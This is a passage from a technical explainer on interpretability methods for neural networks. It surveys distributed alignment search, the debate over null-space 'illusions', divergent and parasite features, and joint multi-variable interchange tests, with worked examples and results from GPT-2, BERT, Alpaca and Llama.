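Language models have many dimensions in which this effect can occur. Each layer of GPT-2 small contains an MLP that expands 768 numbers into 3,072, applies a nonlinear function, and then multiplies by a matrix that reduces them to 768 again. This matrix has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, which means that changing the 3,072 activations along any direction in that space doesn't affect the MLP's output. The activations can still vary along these directions from one input to another.

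Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute very little.

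They trained DAS to find the position signal at two sites, one inside this MLP and the other in the residual stream just after layer 8. The residual stream is the running total to which every head and MLP adds its output and from which later layers take their input. Each swap was between two sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, so a successful swap should make the model prefer "John". The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name (at 100% the preference is gone on average) and how often it made the model answer with the wrong one. The test sentences used names, places, objects and a template that did not appear in the training sentences.

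| Site | What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | Whole activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| | DAS direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| | DAS direction without its null-space part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Residual stream | Whole activation | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| | DAS direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| | DAS direction without its null-space part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Most of the effect of the MLP direction depends on the part that cannot influence the MLP's output. This part has length 0.65 and the rest has length 0.75, close to the equal mixture in the toy network. Copying the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, even though the whole activation includes everything along the DAS direction. The residual-stream direction behaves quite differently, since removing its null-space part costs little. (No direction in the residual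 stream is invisible to every later component, so for this site Makelov and colleagues used the null space of three heads known to read the position.)

Larger subspaces gave the same contrast. With 100 directions in the MLP, the preference fell by 62%, but only by 17% when the researchers swapped the null-space parts and the remaining parts as separate directions. With 100 directions in the residual stream, it fell by 190% and 200%, respectively.

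In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on an MLP with random weights, adding the change that the swap caused in this MLP's output to the output of the real one. The resulting direction reduced the model's preference even more than the direction from the trained MLP. An effect that doesn't require learned weights is poor evidence about what the MLP has learned. The effect apparently depends on the MLP being between heads that write the position signal and heads that read it. The researchers expect most MLPs in such places to contain a direction of this kind.

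Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. DAS directions in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared without the null-space part. This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's weights, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. They show that in layers 20 to 35 ROME's edits have almost the same effect as an intervention along one direction, which again relies on a null-space part. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit took place.

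They recommend running DAS in the residual stream and looking for evidence beyond the effect of the swap. They found two such pieces of evidence for the residual-stream direction. First, only the heads already known to signal the position wrote different values along this direction for the two name orders. Second, the direction was close to the one that the reading heads' attention is most sensitive to, with a cosine of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

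### The dispute over null spaces

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that even a direction the network uses can have a large null-space part, because activations vary for many reasons and this variation need not lie along the directions that later layers use.

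Their example is the third unit of the toy network, which both sides accept as the normal route from input to output. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With base 1 and source 5, swapping along the remaining part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is a fifth of the full effect, so the null-space test would reject the right direction.

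The same calculation for the suspicious direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives 2.6, or two fifths of the full effect, so the test favours it. But both results depend on leaving the remaining part shorter than length one. When rescaled to length one, the two remaining parts are the same direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5, and swapping along it gives 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. With or without rescaling, the test doesn't distinguish the right direction from the wrong one here, because the output depends on a single combination of the three units. This problem is less severe in GPT-2, whose MLP has 768 outputs, and the test did give different results for the two sites there.

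Makelov and colleagues had already pointed out a related weakness of their example. Under a suitable rotation of the hidden layer, (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes an ordinary unit that carries the input to the output, while one of the other two units is disconnected and the other is dormant. Calling one route real therefore assumes that the original units are the right ones. They answer that a similar rotation in a language model would have to mix an MLP's activations with those of other components, which seem to have different functions.

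Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers on a task that GPT-2 gets right more than 90% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. By comparison, IIA was around 85% in their own study of Alpaca, another language model, even on unfamiliar kinds of input. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that changing one component would rarely be enough to change the answer, because four heads write the position signal and three heads are its main readers.

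The objection about low IIA is partly convincing. A researcher who reported IIA would probably have discarded this direction, although one who measured changes in output probabilities might not have. The factual-recall results are more open to criticism, since each of those swaps concerns one pair of prompts. A direction with thousands of adjustable entries is easy to train to turn "Paris" into "Rome" for one sentence, and the high-level model then predicts only that the output will switch to the other answer. Wu and colleagues see the language-model results in general as artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

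Both sides accept that swaps along directions with a large null-space part can change the output, but they disagree about whether this reveals structure in the network or misleads the researcher. Geiger later became a co-author of the version of Makelov and colleagues' paper published in 2024, so the positions may be closer than the titles suggest. On the narrower claim that GPT-2's layer-8 MLP helps to track the order of the names, the random-weights experiment seems to favour Makelov and colleagues, because a random MLP would support the same claim.

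### Activations that the network never produces

Real inputs to the toy network only produce activations of the form (*x*, 0, *x*), but the swap creates the activation (3, 2, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such activations divergent. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, they investigate how often interventions create them and when they matter.

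Simple geometry suggests that swapping coordinates often produces activations outside the set seen with normal inputs. Suppose the activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius *r*, with the source activation at the right-hand edge and the base activation at the top. Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives a point at the upper right, about 1.41*r* from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the swapped axes.

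The AND network shows both cases. Its four activations are the corners of a tilted square. Swapping the value of H1 between two activations can produce a point that is not a corner, but swapping the component along a side of the square always produces a corner.

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and a variant of DAS that learns how many directions to swap. They compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two samples of natural activations, but they stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

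Divergence is harmless if the unusual part of an activation lies in the null space of the next matrix. It can also be harmless when later layers respond only to the sign of a component, because a value of 7 then has the same effect as a value of 3, even if no input produces a 7.

Harmful divergence can take two forms. An unusual activation may produce the predicted output through a pathway that is normally inactive, which falsely confirms the hypothesis. It may also change behaviour that the test doesn't measure. Suppose the toy network had a second output equal to the value of its second hidden unit. This output would be 0 on every real input but 2 after the swap, and a researcher who checked only the first output would miss the change.

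Whether divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. The activation (3, 2, 1) is a problem for the claim that the network normally carries *x* along (1, 1, 0)/√2, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output.

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the training objective, called the counterfactual latent loss, that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones. In a language model with seven billion parameters, the penalty reduced divergence without making the swaps less accurate. A second version, which applies the penalty only along the directions that carry the variables, improved results on synthetic tasks for inputs unlike those used in training. They present the method as a first step, and it does not distinguish harmless divergence from harmful divergence.

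### Parasite features

An altered activation can mislead even when it resembles natural ones. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate this with a deliberately absurd algorithm that chooses a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one. A competent English model doesn't follow this rule, and writes "is" after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". However, it probably has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects, which helps it choose pronouns, and another that affects whether the next verb is singular or plural. A swap that combines these directions makes the gender of the source subject control the number of the verb. The paper calls the result a parasite feature.

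In Makelov and colleagues' examples, one direction has no effect and the other is normally inactive. Here the model may use both directions, for different purposes. Removing the part of a learned direction that lies in the null space would not necessarily expose the problem, and the altered activation may be close to activations that other inputs produce. Sutter and colleagues treat Makelov and colleagues' examples as a special case of their own.

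Their theorem concerns alignment maps, the invertible functions that turn an activation into the coordinates to be swapped. Standard DAS uses a rotation, which makes it measure the difference between source and base along a direction **v** and then add that difference along the same **v**. A general invertible linear map can measure along one direction, **r**, and write along another, **w**:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + \big(\mathbf{r}\cdot(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}})\big)\,\mathbf{w}$$

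The only restriction is that **r** · **w** equals 1, and **w** can be much longer than **r**. A small difference between inputs can therefore cause a large movement.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- Along a separating direction, every input for which the variable is true lies above some positive threshold, and every input for which it is false lies below the corresponding negative one.
- Along a steering direction, activations beyond a positive threshold produce the output that the algorithm predicts for "true", and those beyond the negative threshold produce the output for "false".
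- The two directions are not parallel, and the separation is clean enough that one amount of amplification works for all swaps.

Under these assumptions, some invertible linear map passes every interchange test for an algorithm that connects the separating variable to the steered output. This can be true even if the two directions are perpendicular and unrelated in the network's normal computation.

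The third assumption is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the two groups of inputs lie beyond −1 and +1 on the separating direction, and members of the same group differ by at most 0.1. On the steering direction, all activations lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the output changes at −2 and +2. A swap between groups then has to move the activation by more than 2.5 along the steering direction, and a swap within a group has to move it by less than 1.5. If the map moves the activation by 2 for every unit of difference, swaps between groups move it by more than 4 and swaps within a group by at most 0.2. In general, the assumption is

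$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}} > \frac{\text{largest steering value} + \text{steering threshold}}{2 \times \text{separating threshold}}$$

where the gap is the shortest distance from any activation to a steering threshold (here 1.5) and the spread is the largest difference within a group (here 0.1). The left side is 15 and the right side is 1.25, so there is room to spare.

The proof also assumes that the network agrees with the algorithm on unaltered inputs. When base and source are the same, a swap changes nothing under any map, so the unaltered output must already match the algorithm's. The absurd algorithm fails this condition for feminine subjects, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

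Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations, with stricter assumptions. A rotation can't amplify the difference between source and base, so the separating threshold has to be larger than the largest steering value and the steering threshold combined. The example above fails this condition, because 1 is less than 2.5. The groups must also vary little along both directions. Standard DAS can therefore find parasite features in principle, but networks are less likely to meet these conditions.

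### Gender, verbs and carried ones

The main experiments used maps slightly more general than rotations. Each map rotates the activation, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. The researchers swap the first of the two resulting coordinates. Everything else works as in DAS.

In the language model Pythia-1b, they trained such a map on 400 pairs of sentences to make the subject's gender control the number of the verb. The map had a strong effect on held-out pairs at many layers, and worked best at layer 4. Rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

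The choice of map made a clear difference in only one of two other models. Sutter and colleagues measured how much a swap raised the odds of the desired verb form over the other. In Qwen2-1.5B, at the best layer, the richer map multiplied these odds by about 17 and a rotation by about 8. In GPT-2 medium, both multiplied them by about 12. Perhaps ordinary DAS can find parasite features there, but Sutter and colleagues leave the question open.

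Nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number, so that result alone is unlikely to mislead anyone. The second experiment tested a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, the carried one in two-digit addition. Standard DAS had scored at most 65% on it in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, also with Llama-3.1-8B. With the richer map, Sutter and colleagues reached at least 96.6% at layer 20, where swapping the carry changed the sum by 10, as the high-level model predicts. They trained on 34,400 pairs and tested on 1,000 held-out ones, so ordinary overfitting can't explain the result.

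Two checks suggest that the model did not already contain a carry that rotations had missed. The first removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found and let the model add as usual. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the unaltered model and an average of 99.12% after removing random two-dimensional subspaces. If the model depended on this subspace to carry ones, its accuracy should have fallen much further. The drop is about twice the typical variation among random subspaces, so the subspace may still play a minor part. Later layers might also have made up for the loss, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

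The second check kept the separation between sums with and without a carry, but trained the map to change the answer by a number other than 10. This worked for every number from 1 to 9, again with at least 96.6% accuracy. Carrying a one does not add 7 to a sum, so such a map can connect the carry to outputs that have nothing to do with it. The success with 10 is therefore hardly evidence that Llama-3.1-8B uses a carry at this site. The model may still represent a carry elsewhere, or in a nonlinear form.

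Testing on new words doesn't expose parasite features either. In a third experiment, the model read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and judged whether the sentiment was positive. The researchers trained a map so that the topic, food or entertainment, controlled the answer. On sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all new, swapping the topic multiplied the odds of the desired answer by about 37.

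Plotting the output across the subspace can help identify a parasite. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional subspace and recorded the output at each. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the carry and for gender, both groups of prompts lay in a region where the output didn't change. The groups differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. This suggests the network does not normally use the difference between the groups to choose its output.

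### Maps flexible enough to align anything

Some variables may not lie along any set of directions, so researchers have reason to try nonlinear alignment maps. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) showed that arbitrary nonlinear maps can align any neural network with any algorithm. If the map can be any invertible function, passing the test is therefore not evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

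The AND network is small enough to show how a learned direction can pass without being used. One algorithm that gives the same outputs as AND first computes V, which is true if exactly one input is true, and then outputs "true" if *x*1 is true and V is false. V is the XOR of the inputs, which the network does not compute.

No linear map can pass all sixteen swaps of V. When the base is (1, 0), the sources (0, 0) and (1, 1) should make the output "true", and the sources (0, 1) and (1, 0) should leave it "false". After a linear swap, the sum of the hidden units changes linearly with the source activation, so the midpoint argument that rules out a linear probe for XOR also rules out such a map.

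A nonlinear map can pass by giving each activation two coordinates, the value of V and an arbitrary label:

| Input | V | Label | Output after V is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | false | 1 | false |
| (0, 1) | true | 2 | false |
| (1, 0) | true | 3 | true |
| (1, 1) | false | 4 | false |

The last column shows what the algorithm predicts when a swap brings in the other value of V. Each of these swaps creates a combination of V and label that no input has, such as "false" with label 3. The map has to turn that combination back into an activation, but nothing determines which one. The researcher can choose (2, 1), where the hidden units add up to 3 and the network outputs "true". For the other three new combinations, any unused activations with sums below 1.8 will do. Swaps that bring in the same value of V change nothing. With these choices, all sixteen swaps succeed even though the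 network does not use V.

The same construction works for any finite set of inputs if different inputs produce different activations, the network already agrees with the algorithm on unaltered inputs, and enough unused activations exist to produce each required output. The map is then a simple lookup table that contains the answers. Testing on held-out inputs would reveal such a table, but might not reveal a flexible map that has learned to compute the algorithm.

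Restricting the map to rotations reduces this risk but can miss real variables. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which networks appear to represent information nonlinearly, including one on language models that add numbers using trigonometry. If a model stores a number as an angle on a circle, for example, no single direction represents the number, so a failed rotation may only show that the map was too simple. Sutter and colleagues recommend trying richer maps when simple ones fail and checking strictly for parasite features. One check is to train the same kind of map on an algorithm that the network certainly doesn't implement. For the carry, the richer map would have been more convincing if it had worked for 10 and failed for 7.

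## Swapping several variables at once

A high-level model usually has several variables. Swapping them one at a time tests what each does while the others keep their base values, but not how they combine when several change. To test that, a researcher can swap several variables in the same run, taking each value from a different source input.

### One base and two sources

Each variable needs its own directions, perpendicular to those of every other variable. Let the columns of **V**₁ be the directions for the first variable and the columns of **V**₂ those for the second. The researcher runs the network on a base input and two source inputs, and the activation after the swap is

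$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + \mathbf{V}_1\mathbf{V}_1^\top(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source 1}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}) + \mathbf{V}_2\mathbf{V}_2^\top(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source 2}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}})$$

Swapping two variables at once means rotating the activations from the base and both sources into the same new basis, taking one block of coordinates from the first source and another from the second, keeping the rest from the base, and rotating back. Geiger and colleagues defined the swap for any number of sources. DAS can train all the blocks together.

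In the matching task, B1 stands for "the first pair match", B2 stands for "the second pair match", and the answer is "yes" when the two agree. Suppose the three inputs are:

- Base: (A, B, C, D). Neither pair matches, so the answer is "yes".
- Source for B1: (E, E, F, G). Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no".
- Source for B2: (H, I, J, J). Only the second pair matches, so the answer is "no".

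The double swap makes both variables true in the high-level model, so the network should output "yes". Neither source produces "yes" on its own, so copying a source's final answer can't explain a correct result. But the base already produces "yes", so a swap with no effect would also pass. The researcher therefore also needs cases where changing only one variable should change the answer to "no".

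A set of 1,000 inputs gives a billion triples of a base and two sources, so researchers have to test a sample.

### What a joint test adds

The first new requirement is that the variables be separable in a single basis. Suppose separate searches find a direction **v** for one variable and a direction **w** for another. A swap that moves the activation by some amount along **v** also moves it along **w**, by that amount times **v** · **w**. This product is zero if the directions are perpendicular, but separate searches don't guarantee that they are. If the directions overlap, each swap disturbs the other variable, and the final activation depends on the order of the swaps.

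The variables also have to combine as the high-level model predicts. Causal abstraction has always included this requirement. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026), for example, states the condition for interventions on any set of high-level variables. Single-variable swaps test only the sets with one member.

An invented network shows how the single swaps can all succeed while a joint swap fails. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and four hidden units. Two of them, *a* and *b*, hold the inputs, and the other two, *a*′ and *b*′, hold backup copies. Later layers apply this rule:

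- If *a* differs from *a*′ and *b* differs from *b*′, output *a*′ AND *b*′.
- Otherwise, output *a* AND *b*.

On every real input, *a* and *b* match their backups, *a*′ and *b*′, so the network computes AND. Swapping *a* alone may make *a* differ from *a*′, but *b* still matches *b*′, so the network uses the new value of *a*, as the high-level model predicts. The same is true when only *b* is swapped.

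Now let the base be (0, 0), and take *a* = 1 from one source and *b* = 1 from another. The high-level model predicts an output of 1. Both units now differ from their backups, so the network reverts to 0 AND 0 and outputs 0. Setting both units to 0 in the base (1, 1) fails in the same way, because the network goes on outputting 1. These are the scores over all possible inputs:

| Units replaced | Swaps that match the high-level model |
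|---|---|
| *a* | 16 of 16 |
| *b* | 16 of 16 |
| *a* and *b*, from separate sources | 56 of 64 |
| *a* and *b* with their backups, from separate sources | 64 of 64 |

The last row suggests that the joint swaps fail because *a* was only part of the place where the network keeps its first input. The joint test exposed this incomplete alignment, which the single swaps had missed. The failures also involve an activation that no real input produces, but that is probably not the cause, since the single swaps produce such activations too and still pass.

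The same problem occurs in causal inference more generally. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) gives two causal models over binary variables that behave identically when left alone and when an experimenter sets either of two causes alone. But if the experimenter sets the first cause to 0 and the second to 1, the outcome never occurs in one model and occurs with probability *p*² in the other, where *p* is a parameter of the example. No amount of data from single interventions can distinguish the two models without further assumptions, such as additive effects.

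### Why the AND network gains nothing

The two-unit AND network is too small for the joint test to reveal anything new. Let the base be (0, 0), with V1 taken from (1, 0) and V2 from (0, 1). The swap adds (0.940, 0.342) for the first variable and (−0.342, 0.940) for the second:

(0, 0) + (0.940, 0.342) + (−0.342, 0.940) = (0.598, 1.282)

The units add up to 1.880, so the output is "true", as predicted. But a single swap of V1 from (1, 0) into the base (0, 1) produces the same activation. The two directions span the plane, so a double swap replaces the whole base, and the second source acts as the base of a single swap. All 64 triples therefore repeat the 16 single swaps that the network has already passed. A joint test adds information only if it leaves in place some part of the base that might affect the outcome, such as the backups in the invented network.

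### Matching pairs and entailment

Geiger and colleagues searched for two variables jointly in both of their tasks. In the matching task, the variables were B1 and B2. In the entailment task, they were the relation between the two differing words and whether the sentences contain "not". They made the swaps in BERT at the special token from which it makes its final decision.

In both tasks, the answer depends only on whether two true-or-false variables agree, so changing one variable should reverse the answer and changing both should leave it the same.

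In the searches for two variables, the researchers chose at random for each training example whether to swap both variables from two sources or one variable from one source. The table compares the resulting IIA with the IIA from a separate search for one of the variables (B1 for matching, the word relation for BERT). As before, each IIA is the best of three runs, measured on the training data.

| Network and layer | Dimensions per variable | Both variables | One variable |
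|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, 16 neurons, layer 1 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| | 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Matching, 32 neurons, layer 1 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| | 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| BERT, layer 7 | 256 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| BERT, layer 9 | 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 256 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Fixed axes did much worse on the pairs of variables. To find the neurons closest to a learned rotation, the researchers took its largest entry, matched that direction to that neuron, and repeated the process with the directions and neurons that remained. Swapping the matched neurons scored 0.73 on the first layer of the matching network and 0.51, about chance, on BERT. (The paper also lists scores for a brute-force search on BERT, but all nine are identical to those for the matching task, which looks like a copying error.)

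The perfect score on the matching task is weaker evidence about combining variables than it seems. Two blocks of eight dimensions fill the layer of 16 neurons, so every double swap is equivalent to a single swap into another base, as in the AND network. The rows with two and four dimensions per variable, which both score 0.97, are better evidence because at least half of the base activation survives the swap. In BERT, a third of the activation survives, along with everything at the other tokens, so the score of 1.00 at layer 9 does test the two variables jointly.

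Surprisingly, on the smaller matching network, the joint search for two variables scored higher than the search for one. The joint solution with eight dimensions per variable scored 1.00 on a mixture that includes single swaps of B1, so its block for B1 must work almost perfectly alone. Yet a separate search for a block of the same size found nothing better than 0.90. If both searches ran on the same trained network, as they appear to have done, the separate search missed a better solution. A middling DAS score for one variable may therefore be due more to the search than to the network.

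BERT shows the opposite pattern outside layer 9. At layer 7, for example, the word relation alone scores 0.91, but both variables together score 0.67. Perhaps the two interfere with each other there. But the paper gives no separate score for "not", so information about "not" may also simply not have reached this token yet.

### Splitting a variable into its parts

Even a perfect joint score does not show that the variables are the ones the researcher named. The second DAS search described earlier found a word's identity inside BERT's word-relation subspace, but it did not find an object's identity inside the matching network's B1 subspace.

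This decomposition test can only rearrange the coordinates of the subspace that the first search found, so a high score means the smaller variable was already in that subspace. In both networks, the researchers gave the smaller variable half of the subspace's dimensions.

The test on BERT swapped only one of the two words, so the evidence that the other half holds the second word is indirect. A joint swap could test this directly by taking each word from a different source and checking whether BERT responds to the relation between them. This only works for pairs with a clear relation, since nobody can say what BERT should output for "car" and "tree". The original study had to choose its replacement words with the same problem in mind.

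This changes the description of BERT's algorithm. A high-level model with the relation as a variable at layer 9 implies that BERT has compared the words by then, but if the subspace holds the two words themselves, BERT may not compare them until a later layer. The two descriptions predict the same output when a swap replaces the whole subspace, and can differ only when it replaces part of it.

### Four algorithms for a price check

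In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended DAS from small networks to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA language model trained to follow instructions. Each prompt gave a price range and an amount, with the instruction to say yes only if the amount fell within the range. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

The researchers tested four algorithms, all of which solve the task:

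- Check whether the amount is above the lower bound, and use the result together with the upper bound to decide.
- Check the lower bound and the upper bound separately, and answer "yes" if both checks succeed.
- Find the midpoint of the range, and compare the amount's distance from it with half the width of the range.
- Store the range as a single item, and compare the amount with it at the end.

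Their new method, Boundless DAS, also learns how many directions each variable needs. It rotates the activation as before, then gives each variable *j* the coordinates between two adjustable boundaries, *b*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ₊₁. Coordinate *k* gets the weight

$$M_{j,k} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{k - b_j}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - k}{\beta}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function. The weight is near 1 between the boundaries and near 0 outside them. At first β is large and the edges are gradual, so gradient descent can move them. As training goes on β shrinks, until each coordinate is either in the block or out of it. Where the search succeeded, each variable needed only 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 of the 4,096 dimensions. Where it failed, the boundaries closed up and left nothing.

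The table gives the best IIA at any of the layers and token positions tested, along with the approximate score from a random rotation:

| Algorithm | Best IIA | Random rotation | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 80% |
| Both bounds | 0.86 | 0.50 | 72% |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Whole range | 0.72 | 0.60 | 30% |

The last column applies the baseline correction used earlier for the AND network, which makes the gap between the two bound-checking algorithms and the other two look wider than it does in the raw scores. Alpaca's own errors also make a score of 1.00 unlikely for any of these algorithms. The relevant comparison is between the bound-checking pair and the other two, because the first bound-checking algorithm is a weaker hypothesis than the second and both can be true.

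Several other checks support the result. Wu and colleagues trained an alignment for the lower-bound algorithm on prices from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and tested it on prices from 2.51 to 5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. For both bounds, the IIA stayed at 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the instruction, and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". They also ran the search on a LLaMA-sized network with random weights. The search scored up to 69% there, about the same as always giving the most common answer, and fell to 0% on the same checks.

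Boundless DAS can swap variables from separate sources, but each swap in these experiments took its values from a single source. The score of 0.86 shows that Alpaca's two checks fit into one basis, but not that they combine correctly when they come from separate sources. These experiments would not have detected a fault like the one in the backup network.

### Changing one attribute and keeping the rest

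A researcher can also test separability by swapping one variable and checking that the others don't change. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a large benchmark for this in *RAVEL*, and Mueller and colleagues later reused part of it. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least four attributes for each type. A city's attributes are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

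Suppose a researcher has found a subspace for a city's continent. Copying it from "Tokyo" into a prompt about Paris should make the model place Paris in Asia. The same copy should leave the answer to "People in Paris speak" as French. The benchmark scores both requirements. *Cause* is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and *Iso* (for "isolation") is the average share that leave another attribute alone. The overall score is their average:

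$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. Huang and colleagues added Iso to the training loss and called the result multi-task DAS. The table below gives the scores at the best layer of Llama-2-7B, with results on new entities in the first column and on new sentence templates in the second.

| Method | New entities (%) | New templates (%) |
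|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Leaving the model unchanged gives a baseline for these scores too. On prompts that the model answers correctly, this never disturbs the other attributes, so Iso would be 100%, Cause close to zero and the overall score about 50%. Copying everything gives a high Cause and a low Iso. Several methods in the table are thus no better than leaving the model unchanged, and multi-task DAS achieves only about a fifth to a third of the possible improvement over that baseline.

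Some of the shortfall probably comes from the model rather than the methods. With ordinary DAS, swapping a subspace trained for continent also changed the city's time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task training largely removed such side effects but could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. The other supervised methods also separated these pairs poorly. The attributes became easier to separate in later layers, with Iso for a city's country rising from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

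A good network may not need to pass every one of these tests. For example, changing a city's country to Japan while leaving its continent as Europe describes a place that cannot exist. A network that derives the continent from the country would fail this test, even though that is a sensible way to represent the two attributes. The flaw is in the high-level model, which treats them as independent.

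RAVEL also doesn't test combinations of variables. Each prompt is about one attribute, so the correct answer depends on only one variable. The matching and entailment tasks are more demanding in this respect because their answers depend on two variables.

### Counting and adding

More recent studies have used learned subspaces to compare whole algorithms, although they too mostly swap one variable at a time. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small networks that receive between 1 and 20 items followed by a signal, and must then produce the same number of response tokens and stop.

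At least three programs can produce as many responses as there were items. The first keeps one count, which goes up with each item and down with each response, and stops when the count reaches zero. The second counts items and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal. The third adds up the whole sequence again at every step instead of storing a running total. The first two programs also need a phase variable, which records whether items are still arriving or the network has started responding.

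The researchers looked for the first program's two variables in a single rotated basis, with one block for the count, one for the phase and one for everything else. Replacing the count block in a run at three with the one from a run at seven should make a network in its response phase produce seven more tokens and stop. Recurrent networks, which carry one hidden state from step to step, used the single count that goes up and down. Shallow transformers reached the same accuracy on the same task with a different algorithm, recomputing the total from the inputs at each step.

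In some networks, the alignments were only approximate or failed, and small changes to the task could make a large difference. Grant and colleagues responded by allowing general linear maps as well as rotations, though general linear maps risk introducing parasite features. Since they swapped the count and the phase separately, a natural next test would take a count of seven from one run and the response phase from another, and put both into a third run that is still counting items.

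*Arithmetic in the Wild* found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked what month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The model also represents the months in a circle, so it could have found the answer by moving around that circle instead.

DAS located three variables at the last token: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. Swapping either input just before the MLP in layer 18 gave an IIA above 95%. Just after the MLP, the IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points. The IIA for the resulting month reached 100% after that layer, which suggests that the model combines the two inputs there.

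The researchers then swapped the relevant subspace between tasks. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months often made the model answer "February". Copying it from a month question into a sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. This worked even for some questions that the model had got wrong. In 63% of interventions on prompts such as "twenty months after October", the model had computed the right sum but failed to turn it into a month.

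These swaps are good evidence for an intermediate sum. An algorithm that moved around a circle of months would not need to distinguish 3 from 15, because both stand for March, but the model represented them differently. But the DAS scores for the two inputs come from separate swaps. To test the addition itself, one could take August from one prompt and "six months" from another, and put both into "two months after April". The answer should then be February.

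### More than one algorithm can fit

Testing rival algorithms helps only if some of them fail. In the AND network, both algorithms introduced at the start pass. V1 passes every swap along its own direction, and the counting algorithm's variable C passes every swap along the direction of H1 + H2. C passes because the output depends only on that sum, so the swap always produces the source's answer. The two algorithms are compatible, since the count can be a coarser summary of the same inputs, but a perfect IIA for one does not rule out the other.

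Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They counted 56 distinct algorithms that use only AND, OR and negation, with the depth restricted to three.

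They tested two of these algorithms on the network. For each, they tried every assignment of its intermediate variables to groups of neurons, with every way of dividing the activations into "true" and "false". Both algorithms reached an IIA of 1, and they found 159 perfect assignments in all, not counting those contained in a larger one.

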